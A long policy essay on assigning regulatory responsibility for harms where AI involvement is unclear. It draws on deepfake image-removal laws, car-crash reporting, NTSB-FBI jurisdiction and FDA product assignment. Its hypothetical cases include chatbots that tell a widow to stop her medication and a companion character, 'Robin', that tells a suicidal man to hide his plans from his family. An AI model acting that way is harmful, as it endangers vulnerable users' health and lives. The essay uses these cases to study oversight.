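A change in reporting might explain some of the fall in scam losses in 2024. Losses dropped by 25.9% that year while the number of reports dropped by 17.8%, from 601,803 to 494,732, according to *NASC*, a summary by the finance-industry association AFIA. The average loss per report fell by only about 10%, so roughly two-thirds of the drop in losses came from fewer reports. The totals don't show whether scammers reached fewer people or fewer victims reported.

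The number of scam reports is a poor guide to harm. Reports to Scamwatch, the centre's reporting service, fell by 24% in the first half of 2025 while reported losses rose by 26%, according to FX News Group's *Australians report more than 108k scams*.

The kinds of scam changed too. Scamwatch recorded 77,365 scam contacts by text message in 2024 and 29,058 in 2025, but losses from online contact rose by 21%, according to MPA's *Scam losses rise to $2.18bn despite steadier reporting*. Phone companies may have become better at blocking texts, and some scammers may have moved to social media and fake websites. Reported losses from investment scams also fell, from A$945 million in 2024 to about A$838 million in 2025, while losses from all other scams rose by roughly a quarter. A centre that succeeds against one kind of scam may push criminals towards another, and this would be visible only in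 the overall total.

Britain offers a rough comparison with Australia. GAO reports that fraud in Britain was down 13% year on year in June 2023, 16% in December and 10% in March 2024. It then rose by 7% in June and 19% in September. Something other than the British government's fraud strategy probably caused the initial fall, because the strategy was published only in May 2023 and could hardly have cut annual fraud by 13% within a month. The same cause may have lowered Australia's figures. All the British figures predate mandatory refunds, so they are not evidence for or against that scheme.

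The centre's record looks better when compared with American figures. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about two-thirds, from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $20.9 billion in 2025, while Australia's reported losses fell by nearly a fifth. The FBI counts all internet crime and the two countries collect reports differently, but the gap is wide enough that something Australia did probably helped.

The centre's work could plausibly reduce losses. In 2025 its referrals led to the removal of more than 7,500 scam web addresses, according to MPA, and it passed more than 4,000 phone numbers to telecoms companies. Banks and phone companies were also tightening their own controls over the same years, so annual totals can't separate their effects from the centre's. It is reasonable to think the centre helped, but its share of the 13.1% total change in reported losses in one year is unknown.

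## Can the law make it unnecessary to know whether AI was involved?

It can for some harms. A British bank that refunds a tricked customer doesn't have to find out whether AI cloned a voice. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States have written similar rules for sexual images that require websites to remove a picture whether it is a photograph or a fake. American road-safety officials require carmakers to report certain crashes before anyone knows the cause. Rules like these work best for the first response to a harm and are less useful for deciding whom to punish or how to prevent the next case.

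### One deadline for real and fake images

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours if the person it shows asks them to and did not consent to its publication. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for such requests.

Suppose the colleague from the Grok example finds a nude picture of herself on an American social network. Her request to have it removed must include her signature, her contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is not consensual. She doesn't have to say whether someone photographed her in secret or made the picture with an app. According to the FTC, its chairman said the right applies "whether the images are real or fake".

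The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". That wording is narrow. Someone with an image generator can produce a slightly different picture in seconds, and the person depicted might have to send a new request for each one.

The Act covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from users, and those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email and broadband providers. Congress put the FTC in charge of enforcement and extended its power to non-profit organisations for this purpose, so nobody has to work out which agency is responsible for a particular website. The platform must act first. If it doesn't, the FTC can seek a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

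A platform that removes a picture in good faith, because the facts suggest unlawful publication, is not liable if the picture turns out to be lawful. It therefore has good reason to remove anything doubtful. Suppose only one in 100 doubtful requests is valid, and each valid request the platform ignores counts as one violation. If the FTC caught every violation, ignoring a doubtful request would cost the platform about $531 on average. If it caught one in 100, the average would be about $5, which may still be more than the platform loses by deleting the picture. The Act sets no penalty for a false request, so some people will probably use the process to remove pictures that are merely embarrassing or politically awkward.

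The FTC (2026) also takes complaints from the public about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for them. In its first weeks of enforcement, it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC objected that the companies had no process for removing images. It did not accuse them of breaking the Act by making the images, since the removal duty begins only after publication. The FTC is not known to have sued anyone under the Act.

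### When a prosecutor has to choose

The criminal part of the same Act does distinguish between real and fake images. The Congressional Research Service counts seven offences in it, some for "authentic" images and others for "digital forgeries". A forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person that someone made or altered with software or other technology, and that a reasonable viewer could not distinguish from an authentic one. Prosecutors have to decide whether an image is real, but they don't have to prove that AI was involved, because the definition also covers a picture that someone edited by hand in Photoshop.

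For a real picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the person who published it knew, or should have known, that the victim reasonably expected it to stay private. For a forgery, they must show that the victim did not consent to publication. In both cases they must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years for either kind of image, or three if the victim is a child.

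Threatening to publish a real picture of an adult carries up to two years in prison, while threatening to publish a forgery carries up to 18 months. A man might tell a woman that he has a nude picture of her and will post it unless she pays, without ever showing it to her. Prosecutors would have to find out what he had, or what he was threatening to make, to know the maximum sentence, though she may be equally frightened in either case.

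The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed his victims with real and AI-generated sexual images, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole* reports that the grand jury charged him under the forgery offence. The software on his phone must have made it easier to choose that charge, and there would be no such evidence if a man had only reposted pictures he found online.

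Strahler's 15-year sentence, reported in 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, is a poor measure of the Act's strength. The Act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult, so most of the sentence must reflect his other crimes, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

The government has also used the Act against websites. It seized CFAKE.com, which published fake nude pictures of famous women, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. A seizure can stop publication even if investigators never find the people who made the images.

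A victim who wants compensation may also have to argue about how the picture was made. The Act doesn't expressly let victims sue. A 2022 federal law lets them sue over real intimate images, but whether it covers forgeries is unsettled, according to *Congress’s Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, an article from the National Association of Attorneys General. Judges might infer that it doesn't, because Congress created separate offences for forgeries and left the 2022 law unchanged. But Congress also defined a forgery as a type of "intimate visual depiction", the term used in the 2022 law, which suggests that the law does cover forgeries. This second argument seems stronger on the wording, but victims can't yet rely on it.

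### Images that look like photographs

British law has taken a simpler approach to child-abuse images since 1994, when Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to cover indecent "pseudo-photographs" of children as well as photographs. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The police and prosecutors enforce this law, and a defendant can't escape it by showing that a realistic picture came from a computer.

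England and Wales treat the sharing of adults' intimate images in much the same way. The offence covers pictures that show, or appear to show, a person in an intimate state. A section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, not yet in force, will let courts order offenders to delete images. Its wording is similar, covering anything that appears to be a photograph or film, "whether made or altered by computer graphics or in any other way".

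The law on making an image depends more on how the image was made. The 2026 Act distinguishes taking or recording an intimate photograph from creating a "purported" one. Suppose the police find a nude picture of the colleague on the man's phone and can't tell whether he photographed her through a window or altered a holiday picture. If he had posted it, they could charge him with sharing it without settling that question, but if he kept it to himself, they would probably have to settle it before charging him.

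Since 29 June 2026, Britain has also had a 48-hour removal rule. It applies to "intimate image content", which the UK government defines as content that amounts to the sharing offence. The rule therefore covers anything that appears to show the person, whether the image is real or fake. It is broader than the American rule because it applies to search engines and covers copies that are "substantially the same" as the reported picture.

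A British platform, however, has more freedom to refuse. It need not act if it considers that the picture is not intimate image content, or that the person complaining is neither its subject nor acting for them. Because the sharing offence depends on consent, a platform could refuse on the ground that the subject agreed to publication. The platform and the person complaining therefore need not argue about whether AI was involved, but they can still argue about consent, which may be harder to settle. Osborne Clarke notes that ministers can now appoint "trusted flaggers" to help platforms with such judgments, and can set up a register of intimate images that platforms must block.

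| Rule | Must anyone decide whether the image is real? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US removal duty | No | FTC |
| US publication offences | Yes | Justice Department |
| British law on child-abuse images | No, if it looks like a photograph | Police and prosecutors |
| British offence of sharing an intimate image | No | Police and prosecutors |
| British offence of creating a fake intimate image | Yes | Police and prosecutors |
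| British removal duty | No | Ofcom |

It is too early to judge the British removal duty. In September, Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on adding the 48-hour rule to its codes of practice. It also began checking whether high-risk sites try to keep intimate images off their services. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that staff had contacted 25 services by 26 October, when Ofcom opened investigations into two unnamed adult sites. Those investigations rest on older duties to deal with illegal content, so they don't test the 48-hour rule.

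Ofcom's main demand is for hash matching, in which software turns a picture into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abusive pictures. A woman can create the code on her own phone through a service called StopNCII, without sending the picture to anyone. The method works equally well for photographs and deepfakes. Research from the charity behind StopNCII suggests that more than 369,000 women in Britain experience this kind of abuse each year, too many for officials to examine the origin of each picture.

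Hash matching finds only pictures that someone has already reported, or close copies of them. A former partner with three real photographs can post only those and edited versions of them, while a man with an image generator can make a new picture every day. Hash matching therefore protects the second man's victim less well, even though the law treats both men alike.

### Reporting a crash before anyone knows the cause

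Carmakers and regulators often can't tell immediately whether a car's software caused a crash. The driver may have braked late, the software may have misread the road, or both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, therefore requires companies to report certain crashes based on facts that are easier to establish. It first issued this requirement, called a Standing General Order, in 2021.

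Under NHTSA's order, a company must report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the result was serious enough. For fully automated cars, those results include a death, an air bag going off, a tow-away, and a collision with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. The order also covers cars whose software steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises, with a shorter list of results.

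Suppose the driver of a car of the second kind sees a stopped lorry and takes over from the software, but hits the lorry 12 seconds later. An ambulance takes a passenger to hospital. The company must report the crash even though a human was driving when it happened, and even if the company concludes that the driver was to blame.

A second crash is the same except that the driver switched the software off 45 seconds before hitting the lorry. The car travelled three-quarters of a mile in that time, and no report is due. This seems reasonable, but any fixed limit will exclude some relevant cases. For example, the software might have taken the wrong exit a minute earlier and left a confused driver on an unfamiliar road.

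A report doesn't establish that the software was at fault. In a 2026 filing on the order, NHTSA says the data may show common patterns in crashes or systematic problems with particular vehicles, which may reflect a safety defect. An investigator who sees ten similar crashes in a month can start asking questions before knowing what caused any of them.

By mid-May 2022, less than a year after the order began, companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with supervised driver assistance. Teslas accounted for 273 of them, or 70%. Many Teslas send data to the company automatically, so Tesla quickly learns of crashes that another carmaker might hear about only if a customer complained. Its higher count therefore doesn't show that its software was more dangerous. A company that collects less data will have fewer crashes to report, so a regulator that treats a high count as a bad record will discourage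 companies from collecting data.

The counts also don't account for how far the cars drove. If one company reports 100 crashes over a billion miles and another reports 20 over 100 million, the second has twice the crash rate but looks five times safer in the raw totals. Some crashes also appear more than once, because several companies may report the same one with different details, according to an earlier version of NHTSA's data page.

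NHTSA loosened the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, which should still be soon enough to spot a pattern. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, describes the aims as simpler reporting and a focus on the information most important to safety. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a note by the law firm Sidley, concludes that the amendment "significantly eases" some duties but leaves the basic structure unchanged. The amendment makes it harder to compare figures from before and after June 2025, because a fall in reports could reflect the looser requirements.

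### A similar trigger for chatbots

A regulator could try something similar for chatbots. A hypothetical rule would require a report whenever someone needed hospital treatment for serious self-harm after recently using a chatbot, without anyone first having to decide whether the chatbot had contributed.

The trigger would have to include an injury, because no regulator could follow up the million or more people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week. But no single organisation would then know both that someone was injured and that they had used a chatbot. The chatbot company doesn't usually know that a user is in hospital, and the hospital doesn't know what is on the patient's phone. A carmaker, by contrast, can often learn from the car's data that it crashed and that the software was on.

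Hospital staff could ask patients or their families and send the reports. Or a company could report only the injuries it heard about through complaints, lawsuits or the news. That would be cheaper and less intrusive, but it would have the same main flaw as the crash data, because the companies that listened most carefully to their users would report the most injuries.

Most reports would probably describe coincidences. Suppose a country's hospitals treat 100,000 people a year for serious self-harm, and 30,000 of them used a chatbot in the previous week for any purpose, including recipes and homework. Suppose also that a chatbot contributed to the harm in 300 of those cases. Only 1% of the reports would then involve harm that a chatbot contributed to. If each report took half an hour to complete, hospital staff would spend 15,000 hours a year on them.

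A narrower trigger, requiring an emotional conversation within the previous day, might produce 2,000 reports, of which 200 involved a real contribution. That would raise the share of such reports from 1% to 10%, but 100 of the original 300 cases would go unreported. Someone would also have to ask what the conversation was about, which is much more intrusive than asking whether a car's software was switched on.

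The 30-second limit works for cars because a driving error usually does its damage quickly. A chatbot's influence may build up over weeks, and the widow would probably have become ill some time after she stopped taking her tablets, so a one-day limit could easily miss her case. The word "self-harm" could also exclude it, because she was following advice that she thought would help her. If the regulator widened the trigger to include every psychiatric emergency within a month of using a chatbot, it would cover her case, but also an enormous number of emergencies that chatbots did not cause.

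People may also stop telling a doctor, or a chatbot, that they are suicidal if they think a government office will receive a copy of the conversation. So the first report could contain only the product's name, the date and the type of injury. Filing it could oblige the company to keep the conversation for, say, 90 days, and an investigator could read it only with the patient's consent or a court order. This would protect the evidence without the government collecting thousands of private conversations it doesn't need.

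The regulator could avoid one flaw of the crash data by also requiring companies to report how many people use their products. Even then, a high rate of injuries wouldn't prove that a chatbot was dangerous, because people who are already in distress may be more likely to confide in one. But if one companion app had three times as many reports per million users as its closest rivals, the difference would be worth investigating. A trial in a few hospitals would show whether the reports were useful before they became mandatory nationwide.

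Both the crash order and this imaginary version make it unnecessary to know whether the software caused the harm, but someone still has to know that software was in use. A car can record that. The widow's counsellor might have been human, so a rule about chatbots might not have covered her case. A rule that covered any online counselling service would apply either way, but it would also bring in many human therapists who had done nothing wrong.

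### Finding someone to act, and something to fix

Even a neutral rule needs someone to carry it out. The removal laws work partly because they place the duty on the platform, which is usually much easier to find than the person who posted the picture, but some platforms are hard to reach too. Several services on Ofcom's list have responded by blocking British visitors, which may keep a picture from the victim's neighbours but leaves it online for people in other countries.

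Prosecuting a company used to be difficult because the law often required proof against the people who ran it. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley, section 250 of Britain's 2026 Act now makes a company criminally liable if a senior manager commits an offence while acting within their authority. The section applies to all crimes, so it doesn't matter whether the manager used AI. Prosecutors still have to identify a manager who committed an offence.

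Deleting a fake picture doesn't prevent new ones, because the tool that made it is unchanged, and nobody can order changes to an AI model without knowing that one was involved. British law on child-abuse images, for example, has long covered realistic synthetic pictures, but Osborne Clarke points out that it doesn't cover AI models specially adapted to produce them. Parliament created a separate offence for these tools in the 2026 Act, but that offence is not yet in force.

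The equivalent offence for adults' intimate images took effect on 29 June. It applies to anyone who makes or supplies something that a reasonable person would consider to be for generating such images. A company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making images without consent. A nudify app is an obvious target, but the maker of a general image generator could argue that it supplies the product for other purposes. The 48-hour duty doesn't help with a picture that never leaves a standalone app, because such apps fall into the same gap that kept Ofcom from investigating xAI.

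A neutral rule might be enough to get the counsellor's account closed and the widow's $3,000 returned. But if a chatbot told her to stop taking her tablets, the same model may be giving similar advice to other people under other names. Officials who never found out whether a chatbot wrote to her would have no reason to look for those people.

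## Can one agency take the case first and hand it on?

Yes, American air-crash investigators have worked under such a rule since 2000. A lead agency, named in advance, takes each case first while others assist or wait, and a rule sets when and how it must hand a case on. Work can begin before anybody knows what caused the crash. Two arrangements in health regulation also settle which agency goes first, one for products that are part drug and part device, and the other for false claims about health products. A report about a chatbot would be handled very differently under each of the three.

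### Flight 800

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Paris, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures, but it can't write regulations or prosecute anyone. By law, its investigation took priority over those of other agencies, but the FBI took control of much of the work. Senator Charles Grassley, who held a hearing on the case in May 1999, said the FBI had "commandeered" it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Administrative Oversight of the Investigation of TWA Flight 800* (2000).

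The FBI had good reasons to suspect a crime. The pilots sent no distress call, and several witnesses described flare-like objects rising into the sky. Military missile experts, who joined the interviews two days after the crash, said many of these accounts were consistent with a shoulder-launched missile. A terrorist was on trial in New York at the time for plotting to blow up 12 American airliners. In August, chemists found traces of explosives in the wreckage. An innocent explanation for the traces emerged only in September, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that a bomb-sniffing dog had been trained on the same aircraft in June.

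NTSB staff told the hearing that the FBI hindered their work. Michael Marx, who ran the board's materials laboratory, said that at first only the FBI could take photographs in the hangar where investigators were reassembling the aircraft. An FBI photographer took some for him, but he never received them. Henry Hughes, who led the reconstruction of the cabin, described an agent flattening a piece of wreckage with a hammer. He also said the victims' wet clothing lost its value as evidence when it went mouldy in a refrigerated truck that had run out of fuel.

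Most of the witnesses were critics of the FBI, and the bureau disputed parts of this account. It said that NTSB managers had agreed to the photography rules, which were meant to prevent leaks, and that the FBI laboratory had developed thousands of pictures for the investigators.

A more serious complaint was that the criminal inquiry went on too long. Marx said that by the autumn of 1996 the wreckage showed no sign of a bomb or missile and it had become unreasonable to keep pushing those theories. In January 1997 another law-enforcement agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, concluded in a report that the cause was mechanical. Grassley accused James Kallstrom, who led the FBI's inquiry, of keeping that report from the NTSB. Kallstrom called the charge "a bald-faced lie", according to The American Spectator's *The Ongoing Dissent Over TWA 800*.

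The FBI ended its inquiry after 16 months and more than 7,000 interviews, having found no evidence of a crime. Despite the delay, the NTSB was able to recommend changes to the 747's fuel tanks in December 1996, while the FBI was still investigating. In August 2000 the board concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded, most likely because of a short circuit.

The quarrel arose from a gap in the law. The NTSB had priority in investigating "accidents", but the FBI argued that if a missile had brought the plane down, Congress had never put a safety agency in charge of the case. Who was in charge therefore depended on the cause of the crash, which nobody knew.

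### What Congress changed in 2000

The NTSB asked Congress for priority in every case, including deliberate destruction. The FBI strongly opposed this, because a safety agency would then have controlled the wreckage, and so the evidence, in a terrorism case. The two agencies negotiated a compromise, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 1999* (1999), a report on an early version of the bill. It became law in November 2000 as the *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments Act of 2000* and works as follows:

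1. The NTSB takes the case first. An accident now includes damage to or destruction of a vehicle "regardless of whether the initiating event is accidental or otherwise".
2. If a federal law-enforcement agency suspects an intentional crime and tells the NTSB, the board must make sure that the evidence of it is preserved. The board still leads.
3. The Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides whether there are reasonable grounds to think that the crash "may have been caused by an intentional criminal act".
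4. If the answer is yes, the Attorney General notifies the board, which must give up its priority to the FBI. The board can still continue its own investigation.

If the Attorney General never makes a decision, the NTSB stays in charge. This default is probably the most useful part of the rule, because it makes clear which agency should investigate even when the cause is uncertain.

The rule might not have changed much for Flight 800. The House committee expected the changes "largely to reaffirm current practice". "May have been" is a low threshold, and the witnesses' accounts alone might have met it within days. The FBI would then have led the investigation with clear legal authority. The Act also has no procedure for handing a case back. According to Marx, the evidence for a crime had collapsed by the autumn of 1996, but under the new rule the FBI could still have kept its priority until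 it closed its inquiry a year later.

The Attorney General, who decides on the handover, is the FBI director's boss and so is not neutral either. The NTSB's chair must be consulted but cannot veto the decision. According to the Congressional Record, a speaker in the House said the handover happens when the FBI notifies the board. That isn't what the Act requires, but it may be close to how such decisions happen.

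Prosecutors can also hinder an investigation when there is no handover. The Senate Commerce Committee's *National Transportation Safety Board Amendments* (2000) reported that criminal inquiries had affected the board's work on two other air crashes and a collision at a railway crossing in Indiana. In some investigations, court orders had stopped the board from testing critical parts. The handover rule covers only intentional crimes, so a prosecutor who suspects carelessness can't use it to take the lead, but may still compete with the board for witnesses and evidence.

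Another section of the U.S. Code applies almost the same rule to federal teams that investigate building collapses. A team must give up priority when a crime is suspected, but the suspected crime need not be intentional, and the case goes to whichever law-enforcement agency is appropriate.

### Deciding by the size of the harm

The NTSB also shares responsibility for investigating other kinds of accident with the agencies that regulate those industries. In May 1999 an amphibious tourist boat sank in Arkansas, killing 13 people. The Coast Guard and the NTSB could both investigate such accidents, and the NTSB's right to lead depended partly on whether the case raised significant questions about the Coast Guard's own safety work, which an agency could easily dispute. The House committee asked for a "bright-line test" so that both agencies would know shortly after an accident which of them was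 leading.

In the 2000 Act, Congress gave the NTSB and the Coast Guard a year to clarify their agreement. They signed a new one in September 2002, about ten months late. It lets the NTSB choose to lead the investigation of major accidents, and one of the criteria is the loss of six or more lives, according to Marine Link's *NTSB and Coast Guard Agree on Rules* (2002).

Under an even simpler 2022 agreement on commercial spaceflight, the NTSB leads if anyone is killed or seriously injured, or if debris that could have killed someone damages property unconnected with the launch. The FAA leads in all other cases.

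When two agencies both have jurisdiction, the severity of the injuries is a good way to decide which one takes the case first, because officials can usually count the dead and injured long before they know why a rocket failed. But the type of injury is a weak basis for giving an agency jurisdiction, as the widow's case showed.

### Part drug, part device

A drug-coated stent is a small tube that holds an artery open and releases medicine into its wall. The FDA has separate centres for drugs and devices, and a stent like this could plausibly go to either. The law assigns the product according to its "primary mode of action", the way of working that experts expect to contribute most to its intended effect on the patient. For this stent, the primary mode of action is holding the artery open, so the device centre leads.

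The lead centre keeps the product and asks the others for advice, so this is a rule for choosing a lead, with no later handover. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* records 1,162 such consultations in the year to September 2024.

A company that is unsure where its product belongs can send the FDA a formal request of up to 15 pages, including its own recommendation. The FDA's Office of Combination Products checks that the request is complete and then has 60 days to answer. If it misses the deadline, the company's recommendation becomes the decision, and the FDA can change it only with the company's written consent or for public-health reasons based on scientific evidence.

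Companies can also ask the office for informal advice. This advice is not binding and has no legal deadline, but the office aims to give it within 60 days.

| Year to September 2024 | Formal requests | Informal requests |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 11 | 39 |
| Answers within 60 days | 100% | 74% |
| Average time | 59 days | 61 days |
| Median time | 60 days | 45 days |

All 11 formal answers came within 60 days, but the median was 60, so at least six took the full 60 days. Half of the informal answers took 45 days or less, but a quarter were late. The legal deadline seems to prevent long waits without making the typical answer faster. The comparison is rough because informal requests can be much longer than 15 pages and may involve different products.

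The perfect record also covers only a small share of the requests. Of the 48 that arrived that year, the office turned back 34 as incomplete and companies withdrew five, so about 81% never got a decision. In 2017 the figure was nearly 87%, according to Medtech Insight's *More Guidance Coming On Common Combo Product Designation Mistakes*. The 60 days start only when the office accepts a request, so the deadline gives the office some reason to be strict about paperwork. However, the FDA says it helps companies complete their requests, and some companies withdrew because informal advice had already answered their question.

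Informal answers may be getting quicker. FDA Law Blog's *The RFD Process* (2025) reports that when the office thought a combination product belonged with the drug centre, it answered within 60 days in 57% of cases in 2023 and 81% in 2024. There were only about 20 such cases a year, so the difference could be chance.

### Five years over a skin wash

The deadline applies to the first answer, and a company that dislikes that answer may have to wait much longer. Prevor, a French company, makes Diphoterine Skin Wash, a pressurised canister of liquid for workers splashed with dangerous chemicals. The liquid rinses the chemical off the skin and also neutralises it. Prevor sells it as a medical device in Europe, Canada, Brazil and Australia, and wanted the FDA to treat it as one too.

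The Office of Combination Products decided that the liquid was a drug, the canister was a device, and the drug provided the primary mode of action, according to a later FDA decision. The office therefore sent the product to the drug centre. Prevor claimed that 90% of the effect came from rinsing, a physical process, according to the National Law Review.

The dispute was over the legal definition of a device, which excludes a product that achieves its "primary intended purposes through chemical action". A more senior FDA official confirmed the office's decision in April 2011, and Prevor sued. In September 2012 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, found that the FDA had used a new standard, which excluded a product if chemical action achieved its purpose "at least in part", and told the agency to reconsider. This account comes from FDA Law Blog's *Is it a Drug or Device?*, published by the law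 firm that represented Prevor.

In May 2013 the FDA again called the wash a drug, this time arguing that chemical action was enough if it "meaningfully contributes" to the product's main purposes, according to Fierce Biotech. Prevor sued again in August, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), Collyer wrote that the FDA had "hardly changed its reading of the statute" and had relied on an arbitrary standard. The case went back to the FDA a second time, nearly six years after Prevor's first application, according to the blog Health Law Advisor.

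Collyer's reading seems right, because the FDA's standard gave the word "primary" very little effect. But she ruled only on the standard and did not classify the wash herself. Both sides knew exactly what was in the canister and what it did to the skin, but still disagreed about which effect mattered most.

Appeals inside the FDA can also take a long time. In a petition described by BioWorld, a law firm said that one appeal over a product's assignment had been pending for 18 months, and asked the FDA to set a 60-day limit for appeals as well.

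### The 1971 agreement on advertising and labelling

The FTC and the FDA both have power over false claims about health products. In 1971 they agreed on which of them would normally act first. The FTC took primary responsibility for the truth of most advertising of food, medicines, devices and cosmetics, and the FDA took labelling and the advertising of prescription drugs. Both kept their legal powers but agreed not to bring separate proceedings against the same company except in highly unusual cases. Congress later gave the FDA power over advertisements for some devices sold under special restrictions.

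The agreement is easy to apply to a bottle of pills. A false promise on the bottle is a case for the FDA, and the same promise in a television commercial is a case for the FTC. Some cases are harder to assign because the law defines labelling as written, printed or graphic matter on a product "or accompanying" it. In 1948 the Supreme Court held in *Kordel v. United States* that leaflets could accompany a health product even if the seller had shipped them separately, because they explained what it was for.

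A chatbot's replies are harder to assign to one agency. Suppose a companion app tells a user, "I can treat your depression, and the premium version works faster." The reply resembles a leaflet in the box because it makes a claim about the product inside the product. It also promotes the premium version, as an advertisement would. Either agency could reasonably take the case or leave it to the other.

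The reply "You should stop taking your tablets" makes no claim about the chatbot. It is closer to a wrong reading from a thermometer, which is a fault in how the product works, not in its label. If the chatbot is a medical device, the FDA can deal with such a fault under its device rules. If it isn't, the reply can't be labelling either, because labelling in this law applies only to foods, drugs, devices and cosmetics. Officials would therefore have to decide the chatbot's legal category, which depends largely on its intended use, before they could apply the agreement on which agency goes first.

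A company approves a leaflet or commercial before the public sees it, so an official can ask who approved a false sentence. But usually nobody at the company has read a chatbot's reply before the user does.

### One report under three rules

In a second hypothetical case, a 24-year-old man survives a suicide attempt. His sister finds months of messages on his phone from "Robin", a character in a companion app that promises "someone who always listens". Robin had told him to hide his plans from his family. Some messages are so personal that she wonders whether an employee wrote them. She reports the case to the FTC.

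To apply the air-crash rule, Congress would first have to name a lead agency, because none has this role for chatbots today. Suppose it chose the FDA and gave it the necessary powers. The FTC would forward the report that day, and the FDA would order the company to keep Robin's messages. The FDA wouldn't have to know whether Robin was a person or whether the app was a medical device. If the records suggested that an employee had deliberately encouraged the man to harm himself, which is a crime in many states, the police would take the lead. The building-collapse version of the rule would suit this case better than the original, because the right investigators might be local detectives rather than the FBI. Meanwhile, the FDA would keep checking whether the app was giving other users similar advice.

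The FDA's assignment rule would not help the sister, because only the company can ask for a decision. It could be adapted so that an office received her report and had 60 days to assign it according to what had contributed most to the harm. That might be Robin's advice, a missing crisis feature or a misleading promise of safety. But the office would need an investigation to find out, and the assignment is supposed to decide who investigates. Prevor and the FDA could not settle a similar question about a canned liquid in five years.

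The default would also need to change. Under the present rule, if the office misses its deadline, the company's own choice stands, and a company accused of harming someone would presumably choose the regulator it feared least. The rule is tolerable for a skin wash because some part of the FDA will examine the product before it goes on sale. For the sister's report, a better default would be for the agency that received it to keep it.

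Under the 1971 agreement, the FTC would look at the advertising. The claim "Someone who always listens" may well be true, so the FTC might have no case. Robin's messages are neither clearly advertising nor clearly labelling, and the agreement sets no deadline for deciding which they are. The FTC might leave that question to the FDA while the FDA waited for someone to establish that the app was a device.

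| | Air-crash rule | FDA assignment rule, adapted | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on day one | The lead agency | An office that only assigns the case | The FTC, on the advertising |
| What moves the case | Signs of an intentional crime | A finding on what contributed most to the harm | Whether the words are advertising or labelling |
| If nobody decides | The lead agency keeps the case | Whoever received the report keeps it after 60 days | Possibly nothing happens |

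The air-crash rule fits the sister's report best, mainly because the first agency can start work before the difficult questions are answered. The 60-day deadline would also be useful when agencies dispute who should lead, as long as somebody is already preserving the evidence.

### Why a chatbot is not an aircraft

When an airliner crashes, the NTSB knows at once that there is something to investigate. No event that obvious would have alerted anyone to Robin if the man's sister hadn't looked at his phone. A lead agency for chatbots would depend on relatives, hospitals or companies to report cases, and would face the same difficulties as a chatbot version of the crash-reporting order for cars.

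The number of cases could also be a problem. The NTSB investigated more than 100,000 aviation accidents between 1967 and 1999, or roughly 3,000 a year, and it often asked the FAA to look into the nonfatal ones. A chatbot agency could receive many more reports, so it would need a threshold based on severity, as the NTSB has for ships and rockets. Deaths and hospital admissions would be a reasonable place to start, and another office could handle the rest.

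The FDA's scheme has the advantage that its centres all answer to the commissioner, who can order the device centre to take a product. Nobody has that authority over the FDA, the FTC and Pennsylvania's medical board together. Congress could write a rule for the two federal agencies, but the states would probably have to agree to join it.

The choice of lead also matters because an agency may have contributed to the harm it investigates. The House committee noted that Congress had made the NTSB independent largely so that regulators would not investigate themselves. The FDA decided not to examine low-risk wellness products, so if it led the inquiry into Robin, it might have to consider whether that policy had contributed to the harm. The FTC would have less of a conflict of interest, but it has far fewer people who understand psychiatric treatment.

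A chatbot case is easier to share than an air crash because messages can be copied. Much of the friction over Flight 800 came from two agencies needing the same wreckage in the same hangar. In a chatbot case, the police and a safety agency could each work from a full set of messages at the same time. They might hardly need a handover, provided that someone ordered the company to keep the records before it deleted them.

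## Do joint forums or a single AI regulator settle ownership?

Neither has settled ownership yet. In a joint forum, several regulators discuss shared problems but keep their separate powers, so they can agree about a harm without any of them having to act. A dedicated AI regulator can act, but usually only if an AI was involved. Britain has tried a forum. The European Union has gone part of the way towards dedicated regulators, with a central AI Office and at least one authority for AI in each country.

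### A forum that can't give orders

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has four members, all British regulators. Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (which enforces competition and consumer law) and the data-protection regulator set it up in 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, became a full member in 2021.

The forum is voluntary and has no legal powers. Under the DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022), the members' chief executives should make decisions unanimously, so any of the four can block a joint decision. Those decisions "cannot direct or compel" a member, and a member can leave after giving notice.

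The DRCF argues that having no statutory remit lets its members respond quickly to new technology. That may be true of research and informal conversations, but the forum was slow when it tried to give firms joint answers.

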